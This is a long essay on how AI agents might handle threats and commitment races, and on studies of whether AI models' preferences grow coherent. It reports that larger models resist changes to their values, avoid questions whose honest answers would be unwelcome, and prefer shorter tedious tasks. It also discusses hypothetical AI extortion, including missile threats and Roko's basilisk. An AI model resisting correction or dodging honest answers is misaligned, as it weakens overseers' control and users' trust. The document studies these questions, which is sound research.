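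Yudkowsky, quoted in the forum post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), argues that a rational agent would not be open to threats. He imagines players who are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians known to keep their word. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because it will defect anyway. Behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent should never do worse than one, except against someone who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions. The agent should keep the ability to respond to offers, which can move both sides from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats.

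The post's author replies that a threatener could have a good reason to nuke a rock. If it destroys the occasional rock, its other victims will see that turning into a rock doesn't protect them and keep surrendering. Reputation gave a chain of shops the same reason to fight an early rival. The post received no replies.

The payoffs give some idea of when this would work. Suppose a threatener meets many opponents. Some are rocks, and the others would give in to a threat but cooperate without one. Threatening everyone gets it −100 from each rock and 5 from each of the others. Playing peacefully gets it 1 from each rock and 3 from each of the others. Threatening is better only if fewer than about 2% of opponents are rocks.

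A fairly small number of stubborn targets would therefore make extortion unprofitable. But each target would rather let others be stubborn, because a target that meets a committed threatener gets 0 by surrendering and −100 by refusing. Targets might need to agree to refuse together, as companies might agree never to pay ransoms.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Refusing every bad deal is also wasteful if the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows causal decision theory will take $1, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. If the responder refuses anything below $5, a proposer who makes a greedy offer gets nothing, but so does one who sincerely thinks that $4.99 is fair.

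Yudkowsky has suggested a compromise. The responder accepts every offer it considers fair or better. It accepts an unfair offer just seldom enough that making it does not pay. If there are T units to divide, the responder thinks that F of them are the proposer's fair share, and the proposer offers x, then the responder accepts with a probability just under

F / (T − x)

The proposer's average gain is then just under F. In Yudkowsky's fiction, children learn this rule by dividing 12 sweets. The table treats an equal split as fair and shows the values that the averages approach.

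| Units to divide | Split (proposer : responder) | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 : 5 | 6/7 (86%) | 6 | 4.29 | 1.71 |
| 12 | 8 : 4 | 6/8 (75%) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 : 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 9 : 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

By design, the rule destroys some value. If two agents negotiate 100 deals worth 12 units each, and the proposer insists on a 7:5 split every time, about 14 deals fail and 171 of the 1,200 units are lost. On average, the proposer gets 1 unit less per deal and the responder 0.71 less than if the responder always accepted. This is still much better than refusing all 100 deals. If the proposer responds to the incentive and offers 6:6, nothing is lost.

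People in experiments are harsher than this. They accept $4 out of $10 about 79% of the time but $1 only about 20% of the time, so a proposer who offers $1 gets $1.80 on average. An average slightly below $5 would be enough to discourage that offer.

A proposer can exploit the rule by making a second offer. Suppose the proposer opens with 9 : 1 and, if that fails, offers an equal split, which the responder always accepts. The proposer then gets 9 units five times out of nine and 5 units otherwise, an average of about 7.2. The responder could prevent this by ignoring any later offer, but it would then lose deals whenever the proposer had a legitimate reason to make a better one.

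The stakes can be much higher with threats. A target following the rule complies just rarely enough that the threat isn't worth making. In the earlier example, threatening to launch was worthwhile for the AI only if people were more than 66% likely to comply, so people following the rule would refuse more than a third of the time. An AI that understood this and cared about its losses would not make the threat. But if it misjudged how likely people were to refuse, or committed itself before finding out, the rule would lead to war about one time in three.

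### Ignoring threats and ignoring refusals

A target that refuses threats regardless of the consequences gives threateners a reason to leave it alone. But whatever lets a target do this may also let a threatener punish refusal regardless of the consequences, which gives targets a reason to submit.

The payoffs of the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate this objection. Suppose an adaptable threatener threatens only targets who would give in and cooperates with the rest, while a stubborn one threatens every target and nukes those who refuse. Suppose also that targets cooperate if nobody threatens them.

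| | Target gives in to threats | Target refuses all threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptable threatener** | Threatener 5, target 0 | Threatener 3, target 3 |
| **Stubborn threatener** | Threatener 5, target 0 | Threatener −100, target −100 |

If targets settle their policy first, their best choice is to refuse, because a threatener that knows they will refuse does better by not threatening them. If threateners settle theirs first, their best choice is to carry out threats even when targets refuse, because a target that knows this does better by giving in. This is still a race to commit, but the two sides are now choosing ways of making decisions.

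The table isn't perfectly symmetrical, because once the target's policy is fixed, a stubborn threatener never does better than an adaptable one. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock. But a target that can't tell which kind of threatener it faces should refuse only if it puts the chance of a stubborn one below about 3%. Targets may be able to improve their position by cooperating with one another, though threateners might find advantages too.

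Agents would also have to recognise threats. Yudkowsky wants agents to ignore threats but keep the ability to deter attacks, and a threat can look the same as deterrence. Suppose one AI tells another that it will destroy any probe that lands on a certain asteroid, even if doing so leaves it worse off. This is deterrence if the AI giving the warning owns the asteroid, and extortion if it doesn't. Neither AI's utility function determines who owns the asteroid, and each may have committed itself to a course of action assuming that it is the owner.

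A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, not making a threat, and ignoring it would just be a mistake. Retaliating after an attack is more like carrying out a threat, because it usually leaves the retaliator worse off.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) raises a related difficulty for an AI that makes itself hate giving in to blackmail. The AI might still want to bribe some enemies to become allies, and it is hard to define blackmail in a way that covers ransoms but not these bribes.

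A threatener could also disguise itself as a natural hazard. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder in the road, because refusing to swerve won't make boulders rarer. If agents stand firm only against other agents, someone who wants the road has a reason to roll a boulder into it, or to send a messenger with no power to negotiate. Defenders of Yudkowsky's position answer that the driver should consider who sent the boulder and why. This works only if the driver can find out, and a clever threatener would try to hide its involvement.

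### Updatelessness

Some people expect superintelligences to avoid these races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its starting beliefs, even after it learns which situation it is in. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, while an agent that updates keeps its $100 because it has nothing left to gain by paying.

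In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that updatelessness would not stop commitment races. In the game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but the other driver can exploit this by driving on. Ignoring what the other driver does prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. An updateless agent chooses between these policies using its starting beliefs, perhaps before it knows much about its rival. If two such agents each start out expecting the other to probably swerve, both will drive on and crash.

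Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning anything, because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it. Soto agreed, but said his point was about whether the agent lets its actions depend on what it learns. Making them depend on more information helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and there is no rule for choosing which information to act on that is right regardless of the agent's beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs will therefore choose differently, and some of them will clash.

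One reader proposed that agents should ignore some of what they observe but always act on the results of their own calculations, so that thinking harder would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that every other agent would give up the advantages of making commitments before thinking things through.

Soto also questions the general expectation that a superintelligence would be clever enough to find a solution. As an AI improves at Go, it beats people more easily but not copies of itself, and he thinks cooperation between superintelligences is more like playing against a copy. More capable agents find better ways to reach agreement, but also better ways to cheat each other out of a slightly larger share. He considers it less likely than not that most superintelligences would easily avoid commitment races.

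Competition might favour agents that update on new information. Committing to aggression based on one's first beliefs is like staking everything on a single bet, and agents that risk less tend to last longer. But agents that always adjust to others may lose most of their resources to bullies.

A more hopeful argument appears in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025). Its author sees no need for haste, because an agent can think for as long as it likes about its commitment, provided that it doesn't look at its rival's first. Each side could then claim about half of whatever they are dividing and limit how severely it punishes any overlap. In the post's example, each of two agents claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share that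 each ends up with,

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

so x is 47, and the agents have destroyed 6% of the pie. Larger mistakes are much more expensive. If each claims 60% under the same kind of rule, each ends up with 20% and they destroy the other 60%.

Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to rivals that had turned themselves into rocks without knowing about the exception. Adding it seems harmless, because an exception that covers only rivals unaware of it wouldn't encourage any of them to become rocks. But if many agents reason this way, those that blindly turn themselves into rocks win after all.

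### Making failed threats less destructive

If agents can't stop making threats, they might still agree to do less damage when the threats fail. Such an agreement is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. But agents who disagree about how a conflict would go also disagree about which settlements are improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, where the better choice depends on how they would play. If both players expect to win at Chicken, neither will want to toss a coin instead.

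A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that benefits the parties however the original conflict would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Besides driving on or swerving, B can concede, which gives A 8 units and B nothing. B would never do this by choice because swerving always gets B more. But conceding produces a total of 8 units, compared with at most 6 for any other outcome.

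Before playing, A and B agree to write their moves on paper and to let the result determine what they actually do.

| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement (A, B) | Payoffs with the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A drives on, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B drives on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "drive on" and B writes "swerve", B swerves and A gives B 3 of the 8 units. If both write "drive on", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average.

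Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change doesn't alter which gambles a player prefers, so neither player has a reason to become bolder or more timid. If they play as they would have before, neither is worse off in any of the four cases, and they don't need to agree on which case was likely.

Another version replaces the crash with a payment. Suppose B can't concede, so every outcome except the crash produces the same total of 6 units. The players can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 units if both write "drive on". If both do, they take the 6 units from a peaceful outcome instead of crashing, pay the outsider 24, and split the loss so that each is left with −9, as if they had crashed. The players gain whatever the outsider paid for the contract. An outsider who expected both to write "drive on" once in 36 games would pay up to two-thirds of a unit.

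Such an arrangement could replace a war between AIs with a transfer of resources while keeping the same incentives to avoid conflict. AIs that can read each other's programs might build this in. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that first compute what they would do by default and, if the result would be wasteful for both, switch to something better for both.

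These agreements require the parties to trust each other's commitments. The parties also usually have several possible improvements to choose from. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various methods on hundreds of thousands of randomly generated two-player games. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder for them to agree on one. They might then threaten each other over which agreement to adopt.

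Spite also limits the method, because an agreement can't benefit both sides if one side's gain is always an equal loss to the other. Two agents are in this position if each cares only about the difference between their shares, as agents with spite of a = 1 did in the bargaining example.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped build it. Fear of the punishment was supposed to make people build it sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made it famous, and readers nicknamed the idea Roko's basilisk after the monster that kills anyone who looks at it.

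Nearly everyone who has written about the argument rejects it, including Yudkowsky. By the time the AI existed, people would already have helped or not helped. Punishing those who had not helped would use resources without changing what they had done, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would not do it.

An AI that followed logical decision theory would have a reason to punish people only if their earlier choices had depended on whether it would really do so. Unlike Stormy, who can study Donald, people can't study the mind of an AI that doesn't exist yet. They can only guess whether it would punish them, and their guess would be the same whether or not it later did. The AI therefore gets the benefit of any fear without having to punish anyone. Soares made the same point about promises when he argued that an AI need not keep a bargain with people who can't tell an honest AI from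 a cheat.

People can also take away the AI's incentive by ignoring the threat, as Donald does when he refuses to pay. If someone obeys, a different AI might punish them for having helped the first, and there is no obvious reason to fear one AI more than the other.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives an example that avoids the objection about guessing. People with a friendly superintelligence simulate histories that went worse, and one simulation contains a hostile paperclip-making AI that knows others may be simulating it. It announces that it will one day simulate them in return, and will torture them unless they make paperclips. They read its code and find that it intends to carry out the threat. They can switch off the simulation, but similar AIs may exist elsewhere. The proposed remedy is for people to bind themselves, before running any such simulation,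 never to give in. They could also decide not to run it.

A vengeful AI could punish people after the fact without any of this reasoning, and would be just as dangerous if nobody had ever thought of the basilisk.

### Critics and missing mathematics

Schwarz finds it absurd to refuse blackmail in some of the cases where functional decision theorists would. Suppose a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You might have avoided the demand if you had been a different sort of person, but you can't choose that now.

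The example is less damaging if the blackmailer can make mistakes. If ruin would cost you $1 million, then by the calculation used for Donald, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. So a logical decision theorist facing any real blackmailer would pay the dollar too. The disagreement remains for larger demands and better predictors, and superintelligences that can read each other's code may be very good predictors.

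Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory on the grounds that agents who follow it end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Causal decision theorists do better among people who have already received a demand, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands. If someone set out to punish functional decision theorists, however, a designer would be wise not to build an agent that follows the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to judge a theory by situations that penalise agents for how they reach a decision rather than for the decision itself. This may be a sensible rule for comparing theories, but a superintelligence's rivals would have no reason to avoid creating such situations.

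In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the right choice under that theory were not to have children, you would probably not exist. You prefer a miserable life to none, so under the theory you should have the child. Someone who followed causal decision theory would reason that their father had already made his choice, so they would not have the child and would have a happier life.

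Schwarz also points out another way to build an agent that nobody wants to blackmail. If Donald is so proud that ruining Stormy is worth more than 90 units to him, he will refuse to pay even under causal decision theory, and Stormy will leave him alone. A designer or a training process could give an AI this vengefulness more easily than a new theory of rational choice. Such an AI would rarely face threats, but it would retaliate when it did, and it might enjoy retaliating.

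*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that functional decision theory is better understood as a theory of which commitments to make than as a rival to causal decision theory. On this reading, it can imply that Donald should commit to refusing before Stormy makes a demand. Kavka and Gauthier disagreed about whether someone who never made such a commitment should still refuse.

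Logical decision theory also lacks a full formal statement. To compare its options, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure, which is a mathematical function, gives an output that it doesn't give. This is like asking what would be true if 6,288 + 1,048 came to 7,000. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition like this, so every possible result would follow from refusing, and also from paying. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't know how to define the right way to make such suppositions, and Schwarz doubts that the resulting probabilities would be consistent.

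Without that definition, nobody can derive what two logical decision theorists would do in the ultimatum game. Yudkowsky's rule for rejecting unfair offers is an informal proposal that seems to give good incentives, but nobody has proved that such agents would adopt it. It also takes each agent's idea of a fair share as given. Two superintelligences could both follow the rule and still destroy part of what they were dividing every time they met, if one measured fairness by the Nash solution and the other by a different formula.

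## Whether AI systems' choices become more consistent as they grow more capable

Rules for answering threats and unfair offers work only if an agent follows them reliably, and current AI systems are often unreliable. The same model may give different answers to the same question. If AI systems become more consistent as they grow more capable, the utility-maximiser model should fit a superintelligence better than it fits any current system, and self-defeating acts should become rare. Otherwise, a superintelligence might sometimes ruin its own prospects for no reason.

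The argument from avoidable losses doesn't show how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Some researchers have therefore measured whether a model makes the same mistakes each time, and others whether its preferences fit a single ranking. The two kinds of measurement don't clearly agree on whether consistency increases with capability.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He pointed out that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet but constantly undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a definite goal of their own, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what they do. He also argued that maximising a single utility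 function is a very strict requirement, which should become harder to meet as a system becomes more complex.

To test the idea, he asked volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five volunteers ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

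Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" in different ways. They may also have judged clever creatures incoherent because they couldn't follow what the creatures were doing. For example, a crow might look more confusing than a sea anemone even if it serves its goals just as well.

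A less coherent agent can also be more effective. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An AI that applies 30% of its 100 units of ability to its goal has 30 effective units, while a more coherent AI that applies 80% of its 10 units has only 8. Incoherence is clearly not enough to make an agent harmless. One reader inferred from the post that powerful agents are too incoherent to harm weaker ones, but people harm less powerful animals all the time.

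Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherent AIs would at least be less likely to surprise people, because their faults would show throughout development. Suppose an erratic AI has a 1% chance of launching missiles in any simulated trial, while a consistent AI always launches them in one rare situation and never otherwise. A hundred trials of ordinary situations would have a 63% chance of exposing the erratic AI and no chance of exposing the consistent one.

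### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of AI systems. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

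Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and a model answers it four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 80, 100, 80, 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
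| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The team calls the share in the last column error-incoherence. They take repetition of the same mistake as a sign that an AI consistently pursues the wrong goal, and scattered mistakes as a sign that it has no stable goal. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

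### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety.

On all of these tasks, the models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. It would be hard to tell from such answers whether the model had a goal of continuing to run.

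Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone might have explained the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same science question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent. They found the same pattern in software repairs when a model took more actions than usual.

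Results for larger models were mixed in the Qwen3 family, whose models have similar designs and up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). On easy general-knowledge questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models'. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty.

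In another experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The team concluded that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts made o4-mini's errors more consistent. If an AI's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, variance accounts for 75% of its error. Averaging 32 independent attempts divides the variance by 32, which cuts that share to about 9%. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical in the real world, because an AI can't undo an action and try again. It could still think through a decision many times before taking an irreversible step such as launching a missile. This would help it avoid occasional errors of judgement, but if it favoured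 a mistaken plan every time, it would carry out that plan more reliably.

### What inconsistent errors show about goals

In their summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry that people could train an AI to have a badly chosen goal, which it would then pursue consistently.

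The forum user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the share of an AI's errors that are random is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. A nearly perfect AI whose few mistakes were almost all random could score as highly incoherent, while a rock that always does the same thing would score as perfectly coherent. The random share of an AI's errors can also rise while its behaviour becomes steadier, as in these invented figures.

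| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Larger model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

The larger model's answers vary less than half as much as the smaller model's, so anyone dealing with it would find it more predictable, even though variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error.

RobertM also pointed out that a model can be biased because it lacks ability. For example, a small model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle isn't pursuing a wrong goal. When bias falls as models grow, they may just be learning more facts. He argued that most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving with size, and that none justified conclusions about a superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments don't settle the study's conclusion,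 even if one accepts its definition of coherence.

Hägele and colleagues argue that, of all possible systems that change over time, few optimise a fixed goal, so people shouldn't expect AIs to do so without considerable effort. RobertM replies in a post that few possible systems produce grammatical English either, but training has produced models that do. AI companies are also putting great effort into systems that can work towards a goal for a long time. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step raises the completion rate to about 90%. Training an AI to complete long tasks therefore rewards it for making fewer mistakes of every kind, including random ones.

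One team member replied that they had overstated some of the implications and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The measure doesn't capture how many errors a model makes, or whether it makes the same kind of error throughout a single attempt. In their revised summary, the team call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship with a model's intelligence as inconsistent.

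Readers of RobertM's post also distinguished coherence, or how well a system's parts work together, from capability. One thought Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The same reader thought an emerging orca civilisation would be safer living near nematode worms than near people, even if the worms were more coherent.

An AI can vary its choices without acting against its goals. If it followed Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, it would deliberately accept the same offer sometimes and refuse it at other times. If it were exactly indifferent between two options, it could choose either. This study compared the models' answers with what the researchers wanted, so it can't show whether an erratic answer went against the model's own goals.

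### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A model might make erratic mistakes in a long calculation and still have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the AI receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave pairs of these descriptions to 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary (including GPT-4o), and asked which outcome each model would prefer.

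The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the team repeated each question with the options swapped. Because the answers varied, the team treated each outcome's utility as a spread of possible values with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices, and the team then checks how well these predict choices it left out of the search.

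The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Circular preferences, which would make a money pump possible, also became rarer. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its choices would be circular 25% of the time. The largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The proportion rose with model size, but even the largest models fell well short of always maximising utility.

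Some of the preferences were not obviously intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later, which fits the prediction that an AI will protect its goals. But most also disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

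A model can rank options consistently at one moment and still make inconsistent plans over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and other sums delayed by up to five years, and found that GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. Larger models' choices fitted such a curve better than smaller models' did. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, an amount A due in t years is worth A / (1 + 0.5t) today.

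| When the agent chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $120 a year later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before the $100 is due | 16.7 | 18.5 | Wait for $120 |
| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 80 | Take $100 |

This agent plans to wait and then changes its mind, although it has learned nothing new. An agent with a fixed yearly discount factor, like those in the earlier examples of patience, would make the same choice both times. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise a different feature of hyperbolic discounting, which is that it gives considerable weight to the distant future. A superintelligence that discounted this way might abandon long plans or use resources to commit itself to them.

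The method also can't show whether a model has complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but forcing a choice between "A" and "B" can't reveal a preferential gap. To find one, they would have to test small improvements to one option, like Thornley's extra dollar. A model that always picks the first option would also look indifferent once the team averaged its answers over both orders.

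Other researchers have objected that the models' stated preferences had no consequences, and that many of the outcomes were abstract or unrealistic. People often depart from their stated preferences when the choice is real, and AI systems might too.

### Choices that models have to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues addressed this problem in *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) by making models do the task they chose. The study covered 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest. The others included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3.5 27B and DeepSeek R1.

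In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer from a set of 200. In the last, they chose between pieces of professional work drawn from 180 tasks in nine industries. The team cut this work off early to save money, but the models didn't know that when they chose.

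Most models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it wasn't, even when both kinds of task needed the same amount of text. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The team estimates that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that standard training explains all of these preferences, since companies want models that will do tedious work and give honest answers.

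More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the 200 questions. The correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67, so differences in capability could account for about 45% of the variation between models. However, some of the weaker models strongly favoured options in one position, either first or second, which can itself create circular preferences. When the team left those models out, the correlation was −0.60 across 14 models for the questions, but only −0.25 across 13 models for professional tasks, which could easily be chance.

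Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict a model's choices. But if models become more consistent mainly by losing a habit of picking "A", the trend is weak evidence that they are developing stable goals. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence.

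The choices in these experiments were small, and the models usually had no strong reason to prefer one task over another. An AI that reliably prefers writing metaphors to sorting words might still be inconsistent about a plan that takes months.

### Preferences that don't increase effort

If a model's preferences are goals in the ordinary sense, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Suppose that taking more care raises an AI's chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points but reduces its utility by 5 units. A maximiser would take more care for a prize worth 100 units, because the better chance adds 10 units of expected utility, but not for a prize worth 10, because it adds only 1.

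In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, which were policies or the saving of various numbers of people and animals. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

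The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for.

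| What differed between the two requests | Version expected to be better | How often judges preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do its best, or none | Added appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no stated cause | No stated cause | 59.5% |

The result for ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any of the four kinds of writing. Directly urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect better work and the models hadn't already been doing their best. Larger differences in utility had no effect, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing compared with a competition that had nothing at stake.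 Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking of outcomes may not motivate a model to act, which weakens the case for treating the fitted utilities as goals. GPT-4o's ranking of people's lives by nationality, for example, might not lead it to do anything for the people it ranked highest. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real, in which case a maximiser would have had no reason to try harder. Yet they wrote worse when a win would pay for something harmful, so the stated consequences had some influence. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so a learned habit of refusing could explain the effect without any calculation about the sponsor.

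Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model's preferences might therefore affect which act it chooses, even if they don't make it try harder. This matters for harmful acts, because deciding whether to launch a missile or leave a rival alone is a choice between acts and may need little effort.

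### Extending the results to a superintelligence

None of these studies follows a system that pursues its own goals for months, and none includes anything close to a superintelligence. A trend across current models might continue, level off or reverse. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models then available, and they accept that preferences might motivate future models.

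It would help to have a measure that didn't require researchers to know an AI's goal in advance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed comparing how likely a pattern of behaviour is under two assumptions:

G = P(behaviour | nearly the best for a randomly chosen goal) / P(behaviour | chosen at random)

If an AI's behaviour would arise 20 times as often from pursuing some goal as from acting at random, G is 20. Another version favours goals that reward only a few situations, so that goals that reward nearly everything don't count. Xu and Rivera tested the approach mainly in tiny artificial worlds, including some with ten possible states and four actions. They also used it to tell apart versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B trained with different kinds of feedback, but this doesn't show that the method could detect a goal the model had formed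 for itself.

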